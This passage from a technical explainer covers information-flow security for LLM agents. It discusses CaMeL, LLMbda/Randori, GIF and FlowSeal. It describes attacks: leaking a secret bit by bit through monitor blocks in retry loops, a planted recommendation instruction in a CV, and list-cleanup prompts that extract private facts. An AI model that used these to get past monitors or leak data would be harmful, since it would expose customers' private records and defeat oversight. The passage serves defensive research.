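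Ordinary code between stages can leak in the same way. Suppose the code adds a standard sentence about routine claims to every prompt to C unless the record contains a serious diagnosis. The sentence comes from a public template, but its absence reveals that there is a serious diagnosis, and missing text can't carry a label.

Fenton's remedy was to fix the labels in advance. In Denning's account, Fenton's machine skips any instruction that would let a secret condition change a public variable. It would skip step 1 when x is true, so the output would be false whatever the value of x. This is safe, but the program no longer behaves as written.

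Another remedy, called no-sensitive-upgrade, stops the program at that point. It also stops harmless programs, such as one that sets y back to true before anyone uses it. Austin and Flanagan let the program continue but mark y as partially leaked, then stop it if a later decision depends on y. A programmer can prevent this stop by having the program label y secret before that decision in every run. They also describe a way to automatically find the places that need such labels, but it gives no protection while it is still finding them.

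### Blocked runs and retries

Stopping a program creates another leak. Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, the example stops when x is true and finishes when x is false, so anyone who sees whether it finished learns x. Many security proofs allow this leak because they establish termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores what an observer learns from a program's failure to finish.

One such bit may be acceptable, but a retry loop can collect many:

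1. The first program attempts a forbidden action if the first binary digit of the secret is 1. The monitor blocks the attempt, and the run fails. If the digit is 0, the run finishes.
2. The loop reports the result and starts another program, which tests the second digit.
3. After 20 runs, the pattern of failures identifies one value in about a million.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried a similar attack on a program that had passed the checks of Jif, a version of Java with information-flow control. The program leaked about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A 16-digit card number has about 53 bits, so leaking one would take less than a minute.

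A single run can also leak more than one bit if it produces output along the way. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that publicly outputs each number as it counts up, then gets stuck when it reaches the secret number. They prove that a program meeting the termination-insensitive standard can do no better in one run than this kind of brute-force search. The search would take too long to find a long random key, but it could find which of 100,000 diagnoses a record contains. A progress log that freezes at a step determined by the customer's record would leak in the same way.

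Birgisson and Sabelfeld prevent data that combine a secret with an attacker's input from affecting whether a program finishes. Their checker lets at most one bit leak beyond the intended release, however many times the program runs. Nobody can guarantee that a program written by a language model will finish, but the insurer can limit the number of attempts. If a loop stops at its first success and gives up after three failures, an observer can see at most four outcomes, which reveal at most 2 bits. The program should also return the same message for a block, a crash and a timeout, and withhold the details from the model that writes the next attempt.

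### What LLMbda proves

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found both gaps in CaMeL, the system that tracks data while running a program written by a model. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so a program built like Fenton's example could email an attacker whenever an account balance was above a threshold. CaMeL also runs inside a Python retry loop that does not track labels. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. CaMeL censors those messages, but without a formal guarantee.

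The researchers' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It labels every value and the conversation with the model, and it stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation in a branch that depends on a secret. They proved its main security theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run, and holds regardless of what the model's replies contain. The proofs are about the actual interpreter that calls the model.

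Take two starting points that differ only in the secret. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that a run finishes with public result q. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a policy check. The theorem is equivalent to

Σ<sub>q</sub> max( μ(q), ν(q) ) ≤ 1

Suppose one secret produces "yes" and "no" half the time each. Another may produce "yes" half the time and stop in the other half, because the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It may not produce "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, which would give 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the difference between them is limited by how often runs fail to finish:

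½ Σ<sub>q</sub> |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ average probability of not finishing

This limit does not cover what an observer learns from seeing a run stop. A retry loop written in LLMbda is part of the program, so the labels persist from one attempt to the next. Running LLMbda inside an untracked loop would reopen the second gap. The proof treats the language model as a fixed set of probabilities for each conversation, so it does not cover response times or a supplier's cache. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks on the tools.

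#### The banking test

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Randori practises on artificial data until its program works, then runs the program once on the real data. The model can also endorse untrusted data as trusted, but a second theorem guarantees that endorsement cannot release secrets.

| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
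|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

These figures come from 16 tasks, each run three times without an attack. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the test cannot distinguish Randori from CaMeL without checks.

Across three models, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish a false bill from a real one when the user has told the agent to trust the file.

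About two thirds of the task and attack combinations were easy to resist because the agent's plan would never include the steps the attack needed. The two failures were among 423 harder runs. Even without its checks, CaMeL running MiMo-v2.5 resisted 138 of the 141 harder attacks, so most of the protection in this test came from planning before reading untrusted data.

Better tracking accounts for only part of the difference in task completion between Randori and CaMeL with checks. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it can endorse data. Without endorsement, its completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. The benchmark's attacks did not exploit either gap in CaMeL, which blocked every attack in the completed runs with its checks on.

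The researchers suggest limiting endorsement to a fixed list of n values, so that each endorsement gives an attacker at most log<sub>2</sub> n bits of influence. They have not proved this limit for repeated use. A list works for a category such as "urgent", but not for an account number the agent has never seen.

### Three ways to lower a label

Endorsement and declassification both require someone to decide that a lower label is safe. Three methods are meant to make that decision from the text or the model's behaviour.

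#### Keeping only the inputs that mattered

When the permissive analysis by Siddiqui and colleagues regenerates a reply from the influential messages alone, the new reply cannot repeat anything from the messages left out. The analysis estimates each message's influence, but a poor estimate mainly makes the new reply less useful.

The choice of messages can still leak information. Suppose a customer's record affects a reply only when it contains a serious diagnosis. The method would drop the record for every other customer, so a public label on the reply would reveal that the customer had no such diagnosis. This is another leak through a branch not taken. To avoid it, the program has to choose the messages without using the secret, or give the reply the labels of everything that affected the choice.

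#### Estimating the flow through a model

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. Their method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how the probabilities of the next token change. It approximates this effect as a signal with random noise, for which the information in bits is

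I = ½ log<sub>2</sub> det( I<sub>s</sub> + τ A A<sup>T</sup> )

Here A describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction, τ sets the size of the changes, and I<sub>s</sub> is the identity matrix. With one direction and τ = 1, a sensitivity of 3 gives 1.66 bits, while a sensitivity of 0.1 gives 0.007 bits.

In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to recommend them. The method attributes 82 bits of flow to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text, which suggests that the instruction drove the recommendation. But the insurer could not count these bits toward its budget, because they measure information about small artificial changes to the prompt, not about a customer's diagnosis.

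Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that their measure is an upper bound on the flow from small changes, provided the model behaves smoothly near the prompt. The proof does not show that a particular deployed model meets this condition, and it does not cover large changes. Replacing "asthma" with "cancer" could reverse a verdict even if small changes to "asthma" had almost no effect.

In tests on three agent benchmarks, the method missed very few harmful flows. When a small model reviewed what it flagged, the method matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge, at a far lower cost. Estimates from small models also helped predict flows in models up to 200 times larger. This is useful when a supplier does not share its model's weights, but it is an experimental result that the proof does not cover.

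#### Asking a model to approve the release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the declassifier in a system called FlowSeal. An ordinary program intercepts every attempt to write or share data and checks the labels. When a decision depends on meaning, the program uses a separate model call to compare the protected records with the proposed text. The agent's conversation is not included in that call, and the agent cannot skip it.

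The system responds to attacks that don't look like requests for private information. In one, an attacker gives the agent a list of real and invented facts about a person and asks it to clean up the list. The agent refuses to delete the real ones, which reveals that they are real without the agent stating them. Three such attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items from an agent prompted to check identity and consent. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3.0%.

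FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. With it, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The researchers proved that private data can move to a less protected destination only through the controlled release, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise every hint or paraphrase when it decides on a release.

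Even a low error rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of revealing an item, 20 attempts would reveal it about 49% of the time. The declassifier also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and Shim and colleagues did not test instructions hidden in that text. The insurer could add a declassifier for the answers from A and B, after its search for the customer's diagnosis and treatments. The summary does not need one if the program fills in the clause and date and accepts only a listed reason.
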